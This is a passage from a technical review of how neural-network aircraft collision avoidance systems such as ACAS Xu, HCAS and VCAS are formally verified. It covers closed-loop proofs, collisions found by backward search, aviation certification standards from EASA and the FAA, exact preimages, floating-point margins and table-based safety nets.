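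The third case violates the limit by only 1.5 feet. The fourth takes 159 seconds, and its likely cause is a jump in the network's input. Shortly before the collision, the intruder's bearing passes from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values mean straight behind the ownship, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Networks that take x and y coordinates instead of a bearing, like those in the HCAS proof, do not have this jump.

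Random testing would probably have missed the third case. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters with the aircraft at the same altitude and another 150 million with converging altitudes, drawing the starting states uniformly. At the same altitude, about 17 in 1.5 million encounters ended in a near mid-air collision, and the fastest ownship in those collisions flew at 452 feet per second. The backward search found a same-altitude collision at 882 feet per second. With converging altitudes, about one simulated encounter in 20 million ended in a collision, none with the ownship above 343 feet per second. The backward search found the one at 964 feet per second.

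### The restricted case that is safe

Since most of the collisions involved a slow ownship, Bak and Tran next limited its speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They also halved the rounding steps for position and speed. The program checked 3.7 million sets in 32 minutes and proved the rounded system safe. When they tried speeds from 950 to 1,000 instead, they found the third collision in the table. Limiting the intruder to low speeds did not prevent collisions either, as the fourth one in the table shows.

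The proof covers the rounded system and checks for collisions only at whole seconds. At these speeds, two aircraft can approach each other at up to 2,400 feet per second and cross the 1,000-foot collision zone in less than half a second, so a near mid-air collision could happen between two checks. The proof includes encounters with slightly different timing because it covers starting positions at all distances beyond the sensing range. This makes a missed collision less likely but does not rule it out. Bak and Tran note that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

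For comparison with HCAS, they also fixed the speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second. They proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe in 60.6 seconds on 128 processors. That is at most about 2.2 processor-hours, roughly a hundredth of what the HCAS proof needed. However, Julian and Kochenderfer's proof applies to networks that receive unrounded inputs.

### Reducing an encounter to a single decision

Another approach identifies a set of states from which the aircraft can still avoid a collision, then proves that no output of the network ever leads out of that set. The proof doesn't need to follow the encounter second by second. For example, a car approaching a wall can stop in time if the square of its speed is at most twice its braking deceleration times the remaining distance. If the driver always keeps within this limit, the car never hits the wall, however long the journey lasts.

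*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to an earlier set of VCAS networks with 270 ReLUs each. An advisory is "safeable" if, after the pilot has followed it for one second, the strongest available climb or descent can still prevent a collision. If the system always issues a safeable advisory when there is one, an encounter that begins in a safeable state never ends in a collision.

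Checking this requires only open-loop queries, which test whether the network ever issues an unsafeable advisory where a safeable one exists. The boundaries of the safeable regions are partly parabolas, because an accelerating aircraft's altitude changes with the square of time. Reluplex accepts only linear conditions, so the researchers replaced the parabolas with short straight segments that slightly enlarge the unsafe side. They also divided the ownship's climb rates into 100 narrow ranges.

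Reluplex took 11 hours to answer 42,032 queries and found violations in 3,957 of them, or 9.4%. About two thirds of the violations involved the "clear of conflict" advisory, including some in which a collision was imminent. A separate test with straight segments of five different lengths found the same number of violations for each length, so the straight segments did not cause them.

Many of the other violations are due more to the requirement than to the networks. The regions where a climb is unsafe and where a descent is unsafe can meet at a single point. To satisfy the requirement, the network would have to switch advisories at exactly that point, which no approximation can do reliably. Julian and colleagues suggest requiring safety only where at least two advisories are safeable, which would give the network some room to switch.

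In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues (2021) reduce the computation by checking only critical states, where the right action still prevents a collision but a wrong one may not. They tested this method on a simplified vertical game in which the intruder tries to hit the ownship, using a network with two hidden layers of 16 units. Of 23.2 million cells, only 185,000 were critical. A solver proved 21,400 of these safe and found a counterexample in over 90% of the rest. Only 9.9% of randomly sampled encounters entered a critical cell, so a network that makes many dangerous decisions can still do well in simulation.

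*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) gives the most complete version of this approach. It starts from an existing proof of which climbs and descents are safe, written in a logic for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. A program then checks whether a VCAS network chooses only climbs and descents that the proof shows to be safe. The networks checked are the same size as those of Julian and colleagues.

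The program first replaces the curved conditions with linear ones and uses an ordinary verifier to list every region that might contain a violation. On each region the network is a single affine map, so a second solver can test the original curved conditions without handling the whole network. This test removes the false alarms caused by the linear approximation. The result is a complete list of the regions with violations, in effect the part of a preimage that matters for safety. Teuber and colleagues point out that computing a whole preimage would lose the efficiency they gain by restricting the inputs first.

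For intruders in level flight, they checked eight of the networks, one for each previous advisory other than "clear of conflict". The two used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 violating regions each. In one example, the pilot is climbing when the network reverses the advisory to a strengthened descent, and a near mid-air collision occurs six seconds later. With climbing or descending intruders, even the two networks that were safe against level intruders had violations.

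The two positive results do not prove that a whole encounter is safe. When one of these networks issues a different advisory, another network takes over, which may be unsafe. The analysis also leaves out every decision to issue "clear of conflict".

These findings are consistent with Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for VCAS, which covered smaller, separately trained networks and only the states that an encounter can reach from its beginning. Teuber and colleagues examined every state from which escape is possible, including some that may never occur in flight. Their requirement is harder to meet, but it also covers an aircraft that enters an encounter in an unexpected state.

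### The closed-loop benchmark and later work

*Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) presents eight test problems of increasing difficulty, intended to encourage work on whole encounters. The easiest vary only one or two quantities, such as the intruder's starting position or heading. The hardest, T8, varies the position, the heading and both speeds. Each problem comes with a simple model of a turning aircraft and a detailed model of an F-16 with 16 state variables. Optional complications include a turning intruder, position errors of 100 feet, imprecise turns and a delay of up to a quarter of a second.

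About eight in a million random simulations of T8 at the same altitude (0.0008%) ended in a collision. When the intruder turned at a constant rate, the share rose to between 0.04% and 0.06%. Sheikhi and Bak believed that a full verification of T8 was beyond the tools of the time. Since collisions exist, no tool can prove these networks safe on T8, but one could find the collisions or prove safety for a narrower range of conditions.

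In *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues combine existing programs for the same system. At each step, the verifier nnenum determines which advisories are possible, and the toolkit Verse moves the aircraft accordingly.

A proof can also limit the probability of a collision instead of ruling collisions out. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) proves that the probability of a near mid-air collision is below 6.05% under its model of the aircraft. Such a limit can be proved even if unlikely manoeuvres could lead to a collision, but 6.05% is high. Simulations of an ACAS Xu network gave a probability of about 0.01%, though for a different model and set of encounters.

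Some recent work on these systems addresses questions other than safety over a whole encounter. Ladner and colleagues report on the 2026 competition, where the ACAS Xu problems still concern single decisions. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) uses HCAS and VCAS to study whether test data represent the intended range of conditions. It leaves the previous advisory out of that range for simplicity, but a closed-loop proof has to include it because it determines which network makes the next decision.

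## What aviation certification asks of a neural network

Even with a proof that two aircraft stay apart, a network can be approved for flight only if the regulator also accepts the requirements behind the proof and the process that turned those requirements into software.

### How regulators approved ACAS X

The table-based ACAS X followed the usual certification route, which Katz, Moss and colleagues describe in their 2025 review. Committees at RTCA, a US standards organisation, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, agree on minimum performance standards. For ACAS X, these standards include the decision logic, written as computer code. The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then tell manufacturers how to build a compliant unit, and each aircraft type needs a separate approval for installation.

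The developers supported ACAS Xa with simulations, 279 scripted flight encounters and a nine-month trial across the United States. The main safety measure is the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. TCAS reduces collision risk by a factor of about 8 when one of the two aircraft carries it.

Regulators therefore accepted the table without a proof that it always prevents a collision. The committees judged whether the logic performs well, and each manufacturer has to show only that its unit reproduces that logic. A neural network makes it hard to divide the work this way. If the table is the requirement, a network that agrees with it in 98% of states violates the requirement in the other 2%. If the requirement is a low risk ratio, the network might meet it, but someone has to validate the network itself. Katz, Moss and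 colleagues write that new regulatory processes for neural networks will have to consider the whole system around the network.

### Assurance levels

The software in a collision avoidance unit has to comply with DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, which RTCA published in 2011. Engineers work out the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft. This sets the assurance level, which determines how many of the standard's objectives they have to meet.

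| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition, shown to matter on its own |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major: much smaller safety margins | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor: slightly smaller safety margins | 26 | No requirement |
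| E | No effect on safety | 0 | No requirement |

Most of the objectives concern traceability and testing. Engineers break each requirement down into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to program from directly, and link these to the code and the tests. Code that links to no requirement may do something unintended.

The last column of the table describes structural coverage, a second check for unintended behaviour. Engineers write tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code the tests exercise. If the tests don't exercise some of the code, a test or a requirement is missing, or that code should not be there.

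Suppose a program issues an alert if the intruder is near and getting closer. At level C, one test in which both conditions are true is enough to run the alert code. Level B adds a test in which the program does not alert. Level A needs three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true.

### Why a trained network does not fit

Property 3 of the ACAS Xu networks forbids the advisory "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close ahead and approaching head-on. An engineer could point to the lines of a hand-written program that implement this rule, but in an ACAS Xu network, compliance depends on some combination of about 13,000 weights, which also determine the advisories in many unrelated situations. The FAA's July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes this as a broken link. The weights take the place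 of the low-level requirements, and the designer cannot derive them from the higher-level requirements or check them against those.

Structural coverage is easy to achieve but gives engineers very little information. A program that evaluates a ReLU network consists of a few loops that multiply, add and replace negative numbers with zero. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can give 100% coverage. For such a simple program, this is true even at level A, because one input normally turns some units on and others off. The coverage would usually be the same if all the weights were replaced with random numbers. The test also exercises only one of the network's many linear regions.

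Engineers also list how each part could fail and what would happen next. The FAA warns that they may be unable to identify a network's abnormal behaviour in advance. A jump in the bearing input probably caused one of the collisions that Bak and Tran found, although no component had failed and each advisory could have looked reasonable on its own.

The conventional certification process still works for the code that runs the network, because engineers can trace this code to a list of weights and test whether it computes the right function. However, they cannot trace the weights to what the aircraft is supposed to do.

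### Proof in place of tests

Aviation standards already allow engineers to replace some tests with proofs. DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, requires engineers to state the property in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, justify every assumption, and use a sound method, which is one that never reports a property as true when it might be false. They still have to run some tests on the hardware, because a proof about the code does not show how the processor behaves.

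Reluplex's rounding errors would make it hard for it to meet the soundness requirement. A tool that estimates output ranges from samples would not qualify as a formal method.

If proofs replace the tests that structural coverage relies on, DO-333 requires other evidence that the software does nothing unintended. Engineers have to show that the proofs fully cover each requirement, that the code contains no unintended data flows or unused parts, and that the requirements are complete, meaning they specify an output for every input condition.

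Completeness is the hardest of these for a collision avoidance network. A verifier can prove property 3 for every input in the box it covers, but that box is a tiny part of the network's input range. Even together, the ten ACAS Xu properties leave most situations unspecified. The score table specifies an advisory at every grid point, but someone would still have to decide what the network should do between those points.

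DO-330, a companion standard, covers the tools engineers use to develop and verify software. Engineers have to qualify a tool if they rely on its output without checking it, and the requirements are stricter for tools that could do more damage. A program that generates airborne code could introduce an error, so for level A software it needs the strictest of five qualification levels, TQL-1. A verification tool can only miss an error, so it usually needs the least strict, TQL-5. For TQL-5, engineers mainly have to define what the tool must do in the project and show that it does so. If they also use its results to skip other verification work on level A or B software, the tool needs TQL-4, which adds evidence about how its developers specified and checked it. A neural network verifier that replaced coverage testing for such software would probably need TQL-4.

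A tool may not need qualification if something else checks its output. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) applies this principle to AI-based tools whose outputs are fully and independently verified. A neural network verifier could produce a proof for a small, separate program to check, so that only the small program would need qualification.

### EASA's learning assurance

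EASA has written general guidance before approving many systems. Its main document is a 283-page concept paper on machine learning, whose Issue 02 appeared in March 2024. EASA describes the paper's objectives as usable but not definitive. The agency already applies its concept papers to individual certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for novel designs.

The paper classifies AI systems by how they share work with people. At AI level 1 they assist a person, at level 2 they cooperate with one, and at level 3 they operate with little or no human intervention. A network that displays advisories to a pilot would probably be level 1, while one that turns an unmanned aircraft by itself would be level 2 or 3. These levels are separate from assurance levels A to E, which depend on the consequences of failure.

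Applicants also have to define an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the network is meant to work. For HCAS, this would include the intruder's position and heading, the two fixed speeds, the time until vertical separation is lost, and the previous advisory. The training data have to represent the whole domain, and any proof has to cover it. A narrower domain makes the proof easier but limits when the aircraft can rely on the network. For example, an aircraft relying on Bak and Tran's proof for fast ownships would need another way to avoid collisions at lower speeds.

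Conventional development follows a V-shaped process, down from the requirements to the code and back up through testing. EASA adds a second V for learning, which makes a W. For a collision avoidance network, the process would run roughly as follows.

1. Define the network's requirements and operational design domain.
2. Collect and check the data, and divide them into sets for training, validation and testing.
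3. Train the network and record how each version was produced.
4. Verify the trained network against its requirements.
5. Convert it into software for the aircraft's computer and show that this does not degrade its behaviour.
6. Test the software on that computer and integrate it into the aircraft.

If the conversion in the fifth step rounds the weights, the boundaries between advisories move slightly, so a property proved for the trained network may not hold for the converted one. The engineers would then have to repeat the proof or bound the effect of the rounding.

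### Generalisation, stability and robustness

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's objectives include a measurable limit on generalisation error, the difference between a network's performance on its training data and on new inputs. When a network imitates a score table, engineers can train it on every grid point in the table, so the new inputs are the points in between.

A simple limit comes from testing the finished network on n independent inputs that played no part in its training. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate exceeds the measured rate by no more than

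√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With a million inputs and δ = 0.001, this margin is about 0.19 percentage points. A measured error rate of 2% would then imply a true rate of at most 2.19%, but the errors could be anywhere, including just before a collision. To show with 99.9% confidence that fewer than one input in ten million gives a wrong advisory, engineers would need to test about 69 million independent inputs without an error. Even then, the result would apply only to encounters distributed like the test inputs.

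Stability means that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. Robustness means that the network still performs acceptably with noisy data or in unusual conditions. In collision avoidance, two inputs on opposite sides of a boundary between advisories can be arbitrarily close together, so stability cannot require nearby inputs to always produce the same advisory. Engineers could instead limit how fast the scores change, or forbid a direct switch from strong left to strong right.

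Christensen and colleagues conclude that statistical testing alone cannot meet EASA's objectives, because no finite set of tests covers every input. They propose a safety net as one solution. They also find that formal verification has so far proved selected properties of collision avoidance networks, but not that the networks agree with the table across its whole discretised range.

### The joint industry standard

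Since 2019, EUROCAE's working group WG-114 and SAE International's committee G-34 have been writing a common standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. If both regulators accept it, a manufacturer could submit the same evidence to each, as with DO-178C.

The standard treats one or more trained models, together with the processing of their inputs and outputs, as a single unit called a machine learning constituent, which goes through its own development process before the existing software and hardware standards apply. According to a presentation of the draft, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only supervised learning and networks that do not change in service. A collision avoidance network trained on a score table meets both conditions. A network trained by reinforcement learning, which learns from simulated encounters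 instead of labelled examples, would not be covered until a later issue.

The work is behind schedule. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. The committees then aimed to publish in June 2026. As of early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. The group plans to publish the supporting information and example uses by the end of June 2027.

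### The FAA's project-by-project approach

The FAA is starting with individual projects and plans to write general guidance based on what it learns from them. It expects its existing regulations to be adequate for trained networks, because they require a system to perform its intended function safely without prescribing how to build it. The guidance on showing compliance needs to change. For each new project, the FAA and the applicant agree on the necessary evidence in a document called an issue paper.

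The best-known example is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needs a lot of computing power. Collins described the network, its operational design domain, its training data and its test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper setting out how such evidence could show compliance. The function is at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, present the network as proof that existing processes can handle machine learning. The example is encouraging, but a poor cruising altitude is much less dangerous than a turn towards another aircraft.

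The FAA is also exploring an alternative to long lists of objectives. It would ask for arguments that a system has three properties:

- **Intent:** the specified behaviour is what people actually need.
- **Correctness:** the system behaves as specified.
- **Innocuity:** nothing beyond the specified behaviour causes unacceptable harm.

The FAA calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI. Structural coverage addresses this challenge in ordinary software but not in a neural network.

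The two regulators disagree mainly about where to look for evidence. EASA's guidance covers the whole learning process, including the data, because it holds that a network's behaviour cannot be separated from how it learned. The FAA worries that ED-324 emphasises the development process too much and the finished network too little. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics such as expected error, sensitivity to small input changes, and how well the data cover the possible inputs. Engineers can calculate the sensitivity of a ReLU network's scores exactly within each linear region, because the network is a single affine map there.

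EASA tells applicants early what to expect, but it has to write detailed objectives with little experience of approved systems. The FAA can fit its requirements to a real product, but it acknowledges that uncertainty about acceptable methods discourages companies from bringing products to market. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that if the two approaches do not converge, manufacturers may have to certify the same network twice.

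### Formal methods in the new guidance

Both regulators treat formal methods for neural networks as promising but unsettled. The FAA says that new assurance methods may include criteria for choosing formal methods suited to "the stochastic nature of AI". That phrase fits training, which usually involves random choices, better than a finished collision avoidance network, which always gives the same scores for the same input. The roadmap lists formal and numerical methods as a research topic, and an assessment of numerical methods is planned for the second quarter of 2026. It names DO-178C and DO-330 among the standards that might be extended to AI, but not DO-333, and it does not specify how much testing a proof could replace.

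According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA is exploring formal analysis of neural networks as an acceptable means of compliance, along with monitors that check a network during flight. The 2025 presentation of ED-324 emphasises measured performance and acceptable error rates but does not mention formal proof. An applicant who wanted to rely on a proof would therefore probably have to negotiate with the regulator over how much it counts as evidence.

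### What is in force and which levels are open

As of early December 2026, neither the joint standard nor EASA's proposed rules are final.

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024; EASA uses it in individual projects |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | Proposed on 3 June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |
| EASA's proposed AI specifications, NPA 2025-07 | Proposed on 10 November 2025 for a three-month consultation |
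| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft; target date 31 December 2026 |
| FAA roadmap, Version I | Published in July 2024; a plan, not a set of rules |

EASA (2026) announced that the proposed Issue 03 extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to AI level 3. NPA 2025-07 would turn the agency's work into detailed specifications that also implement the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026, but EASA's September conference paper does not list one among its recent work. The FAA planned its first position papers on specific uses of machine learning for early 2026 but set no date for the advisory circulars that would give general guidance.

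EASA will initially accept only applications with no machine learning component at level A or B, and ED-324 will cover only levels C and D. The FAA sets no formal limit but wants to begin with low-risk functions. In 2024 it estimated that harmonised methods for high-risk trained systems might be possible between 2027 and 2029. Neither regulator lets a network meet a lower standard just because it is a small part of a larger system.

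This probably rules out a neural version of ACAS X on airliners for now. Christensen and colleagues say that a wrong advisory could lead to a catastrophe, which would put the network at level A. Even if regulators classed the effect as only hazardous, the network would still be at level B. Small drones are a more likely place to start, because a crash usually endangers fewer people. The FAA suggests that level D may be appropriate for them even when a failure could lead to loss of control.

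## What preimages can and cannot contribute to a certification case

Applicants for certification submit any proof as part of an argument, in which each claim about the aircraft rests on evidence and on premises that a reviewer can challenge. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau et al., 2022) builds such an argument for a neural version of ACAS Xu, aimed at the joint industry standard. Preimages could support four kinds of claim in an argument of this kind, and researchers have demonstrated each only in part.

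| Claim | Demonstrated | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The network meets a requirement throughout a region | Exact methods settled property 3 for individual ACAS Xu networks | Complete preimages over the full input range of such a network |
| The network differs from the table only in known places | Comparison at every grid point, and box by box at fixed speeds | The exact set of disagreements, computed from preimages |
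| The network has no unintended behaviour | Islands visible in a sampled plot | An automatic search for islands in exact preimages |
| Reviewers can see the whole policy | An exact map of a 16-unit network at one heading | Exact maps of full-size networks at every heading |

### Requirements over a continuous region

Showing that none of the polyhedra in an advisory's preimage overlaps a region proves that the network never gives that advisory there. The argument depends on the list of polyhedra being complete and on the requirement describing what the aircraft needs.

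The second premise is easy to overlook. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026), Boniol, Brunel and colleagues checked the ten Reluplex properties against the five ACAS Xu score tables, one for each previous advisory, instead of against networks. Two tables violate property 5, which requires a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Two violate property 7, which forbids strong turns when vertical separation will last another 100 seconds. Either these tables contain faults or the properties are too strict for some previous advisories, and no analysis of a network can determine which.

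The comparison also helps diagnose the networks. Katz and colleagues attributed the violation of property 8 to a mismatch between the network and its table, and the table does satisfy the property.

However, checking the table covers only its grid points. Property 3 allows a 6.8-degree range of bearings centered on straight ahead. The tables have 39 bearing values for the full circle, so if these are evenly spaced, at most one falls within that range. "Valid" then means that the table gives an acceptable advisory at a few points, whereas a verifier or a preimage covers the whole box.

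Preimages also suit requirements that link several inputs. Boniol and colleagues add a property for an intruder that approaches from behind at a speed no greater than the ownship's. They describe such relations as difficult for neural network verifiers, which usually work with boxes, where each input has its own fixed range. When the preimage is a list of polyhedra, the condition on the two speeds is one more linear inequality.

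### Where the network and the table disagree

If the table is the specification, the most useful set is the one where the network departs from it. Let Yₐ be the scores for which advisory a is best, and let T_b be the states in which the table gives advisory b. The disagreement set is the union of

f⁻¹(Yₐ) ∩ T_b

over all pairs of different advisories a and b. An engineer could measure this set, look for disagreements that turn the aircraft towards the intruder, and retrain the network or correct it there.

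The argument depends on the table giving an advisory at every state, but a table has entries only at its grid points. Suppose the system issues the advisory with the higher score, and "weak right" scores 3 less than "weak left" at the grid point x = 0 and 1 more at the next grid point, x = 10. If the system interpolates the scores, the advisory switches from left to right at x = 7.5. If it uses the nearest grid point, the advisory switches at x = 5. A network that reproduces the interpolated scores exactly would disagree with the nearest-point table between x = 5 and x = 7.5, a quarter of the interval.

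The choice also affects whether polyhedra can represent the disagreement set exactly. With the nearest-point rule, each T_b is a union of boxes in the table's coordinates. If the network takes the same coordinates as inputs, the disagreement set is exactly a union of polyhedra. The usual interpolation in several dimensions multiplies inputs together, so T_b has curved boundaries, which polyhedra can only approximate.

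Measuring disagreement is important because a network can match its table well on average but poorly in the states that matter. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the ACAS Xu networks with their tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92–99% of the states where the table gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57–70% of those where it advises a turn. Part of this gap may come from a change in the tables. The new tables contain about 450 million states in total, while the table that Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen compressed had 120 million.

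### Islands and other unintended behaviour

The islands of "strong right" inside a "weak right" region are the best-known example of behaviour that nobody specified. They appear in Julian and Kochenderfer's plot of an HCAS network, for an intruder crossing at right angles with vertical separation already lost and no previous alert. The islands show why an exact map would be useful, but Matoba and Fleuret noticed them in this plot, which samples the network on a fine grid, rather than by computing a preimage.

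With an exact preimage, a program could search for islands by grouping the "strong right" polyhedra into connected regions and listing every region whose neighbours all belong to "weak right". The search should use all three inputs, because islands that look separate in a slice at one heading may join at another, just as two fingers look separate in a slice through a hand.

The program could also estimate how long an aircraft would stay inside an island. When the aircraft cross at right angles at the fixed HCAS speeds, the intruder moves at about 272 feet per second relative to the ownship. If neither aircraft turned, the intruder would cross an island 1,000 feet wide in less than four seconds, and the system would issue three to four advisories in that time at one per second.

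Computing the preimages of all the advisories comes closer than structural coverage to what the FAA calls innocuity, because together they account for every input. The preimages don't show which behavior is unintended, so someone still has to decide which shapes are suspicious. An isolated region where the network advises a strong turn may be a training error or the right advisory for an awkward encounter geometry. Matoba and Fleuret judge a policy by whether its plot looks plausible, which is reasonable for research but hard to turn into a pass criterion.

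### A map for reviewers

A reviewer who cannot interpret a network's 13,000 weights can still read a diagram of which advisory an intruder at each position would trigger. An exact diagram also covers the positions between sample points, and a second program can check the equations that define its edges.

There are too many diagrams for a reviewer to inspect them all. HCAS has 40 networks, so one plot per degree of relative heading would make 14,400 plots. ACAS Xu adds two speed variables, so no reviewer could look at more than a small fraction of its plots. The map is more useful as a database that reviewers can search for specific cases, such as where a strong left advisory borders a strong right one, and they would then plot only the results.

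### From real numbers to flight code

The exact methods treat a network as a function of real numbers. An aircraft's computer typically uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round after every operation. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice leaves it unchanged, but adding 2 once gives 16,777,218. A network's scores therefore depend slightly on the order in which the code adds terms, so two correct-looking programs with identical weights can issue different advisories near a boundary.

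Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* using SoftSign, the function x/(1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic, SoftSign always rises for positive inputs, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger input. They note that such discrepancies can invalidate many proofs from neural network verifiers.

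An obvious remedy is to verify the code itself, but general-purpose software verifiers could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time when Manino and colleagues tested them. They ran eight verifiers on 912 small C programs, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave the correct verdict for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%. These tools have improved over the years, though not steadily.

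A margin offers a more practical route. Suppose an engineer can show that no score computed by the flight code differs from the exact score by more than δ. If the highest score wins and the code issues "strong right", the exact score of "strong right" is at most 2δ below each of the others. The engineer can therefore start the backward calculation from

y₅ ≥ yⱼ − 2δ for every other advisory j

instead of from y₅ ≥ yⱼ. In the form b − Ay ≥ 0, only b changes, from 0 to 2δ. The resulting preimage contains every input for which the code could issue "strong right", so a proof that this set avoids a region also holds for the code. The bound δ has to apply to the compiled program on the actual processor, including any rounding of the inputs and weights.

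### Errors in the preimage program

The program that computes the preimage also uses floating-point numbers. A rounding error may cause it to discard a thin polyhedron as empty, and if that polyhedron contained the only violation, the proof would be wrong. Adding a spurious polyhedron is less harmful when the claim is that something never happens, since it can only cause a false alarm.

The program therefore probably needs qualification as a verification tool, unless a separate checker confirms its output. The checker can easily confirm one listed piece by following its activation pattern through the network and comparing the inequalities. Confirming that no piece is missing is harder, but the listed linear regions leave no gap if every face of every region either lies on the edge of the input range or borders another listed region. A small program using exact fractions could test this, although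 it would take a long time if there were millions of regions.

### Measured states and whole encounters

A preimage describes which measured inputs produce an advisory, but safety depends on where the aircraft actually are. If each measured input can be wrong by up to e, an engineer can widen every polyhedron in the preimage to allow for the error. For example, if "clear of conflict" occurs only at measured ranges of 4,000 feet or more, and the range error is at most 200 feet, it occurs only at true ranges of 3,800 feet or more. For an inequality aᵀx ≤ b with several inputs, increasing b by e times the sum of the absolute values of a's entries always covers the error. The value of e has to come from sensor tests because it can't be obtained from the preimage.

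ACAS X makes this harder because it averages scores over several states the aircraft might be in, so the preimage of a single evaluation does not describe the system's decision. If the system weights ten candidate states with three inputs each, the combined decision depends on 30 inputs, and the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Encounters with several intruders cause the same problem.

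Even with perfect sensors, one correct decision does not make an encounter safe, as the collisions found by Bak and Tran show. Julian and Kochenderfer call the Reluplex properties "sanity checks" for this reason. A preimage can be used in a proof about a whole encounter, but that proof also needs a model of the aircraft and the pilot.

### Safety nets

An engineer can have the system override a network where it is wrong, instead of proving that the network is right. In a safety net, a check module looks up the current state in a stored table of exceptions. If the state is there, the module uses the advisory from the original score table. Otherwise, it uses the network's advisory.

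In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour, De Grancey and colleagues built an early version for the horizontal logic. They fixed the ownship's speed at 438 feet per second and the intruder's at 414, assumed that vertical separation was already lost, and divided the three remaining inputs into 304,000 boxes with corners at the table's grid points. A network passes in a box if every advisory it can issue there also appears in the table for at least one of the box's corners. DeepPoly, which computes bounds on the scores, processed the boxes in about 15 minutes. The slower solvers Reluplex and Planet then took 48 to 63 hours on the boxes it left undecided. Any box that failed went into the table of exceptions. Covering all speeds would multiply the number of boxes by 121, to about 37 million.

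In 2026, Christensen and colleagues published safety nets for HCAS and VCAS, along with the code and the trained networks. They ran each network at every grid point and stored each point where its advisory differed from the table's as an exception. They trained and tested on the same data because the aim was to memorise a finite table. ReLU networks left fewer exceptions than LeakyReLU or GELU networks, so this design can keep the structure that makes exact preimages possible.

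| | Damour and colleagues | Christensen and colleagues, HCAS | Christensen and colleagues, VCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they checked | 304,000 boxes | 2.15 million grid points | 36.5 million grid points |
| Network agrees with table | 95.4–95.8% | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 122–218 MB | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of exceptions | 39–162 kB | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Covers unrounded inputs | yes, at the two fixed speeds | no | no |

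(One MiB is about 1.05 MB.)

Christensen and colleagues compare their safety nets, which total 4.76 MiB for HCAS and 222.83 MiB for VCAS, with the 4 GiB needed for an ACAS Xu table. This makes the saving look larger than it is. The HCAS table takes only 40.6 MB and the VCAS table 1.22 GB, so the safety nets are about eight and five times smaller. The safety nets also store only the best advisory, not the scores. A plain list of the best advisory at every grid point, at one byte each, would take 2.2 MB for HCAS and 36.5 MB for VCAS, less than either safety net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact file format would reduce the VCAS total to about 20 MiB. The case for the design is stronger for the full ACAS Xu specification, where such a list would need more than a gigabyte for a single combination of previous advisory and time.

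Boniol and colleagues do not use a network. They store the best advisories in binary decision diagrams, graphs that reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions and store repeated parts only once. Each of the five tables shrinks from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB, with the same advisory at every grid point. In effect, the diagrams are exact preimages of the advisories under the table. This compression removes the main reason for using a network when there is only one intruder. With several intruders, the system needs scores, which neither these diagrams nor the 2026 safety nets provide.

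### What lies between the grid points

A check at grid points can succeed even if the network has an island between them. Suppose the table gives "weak right" at x = 0 and x = 10, and the network's score for "strong right" minus its score for "weak right" is

ReLU(x − 4) − 2 ReLU(x − 5) + ReLU(x − 6) − ½

At both grid points this equals −½, so the network's choice matches the table and the safety net stores no exception. At x = 5 it equals +½, and the network would choose "strong right".

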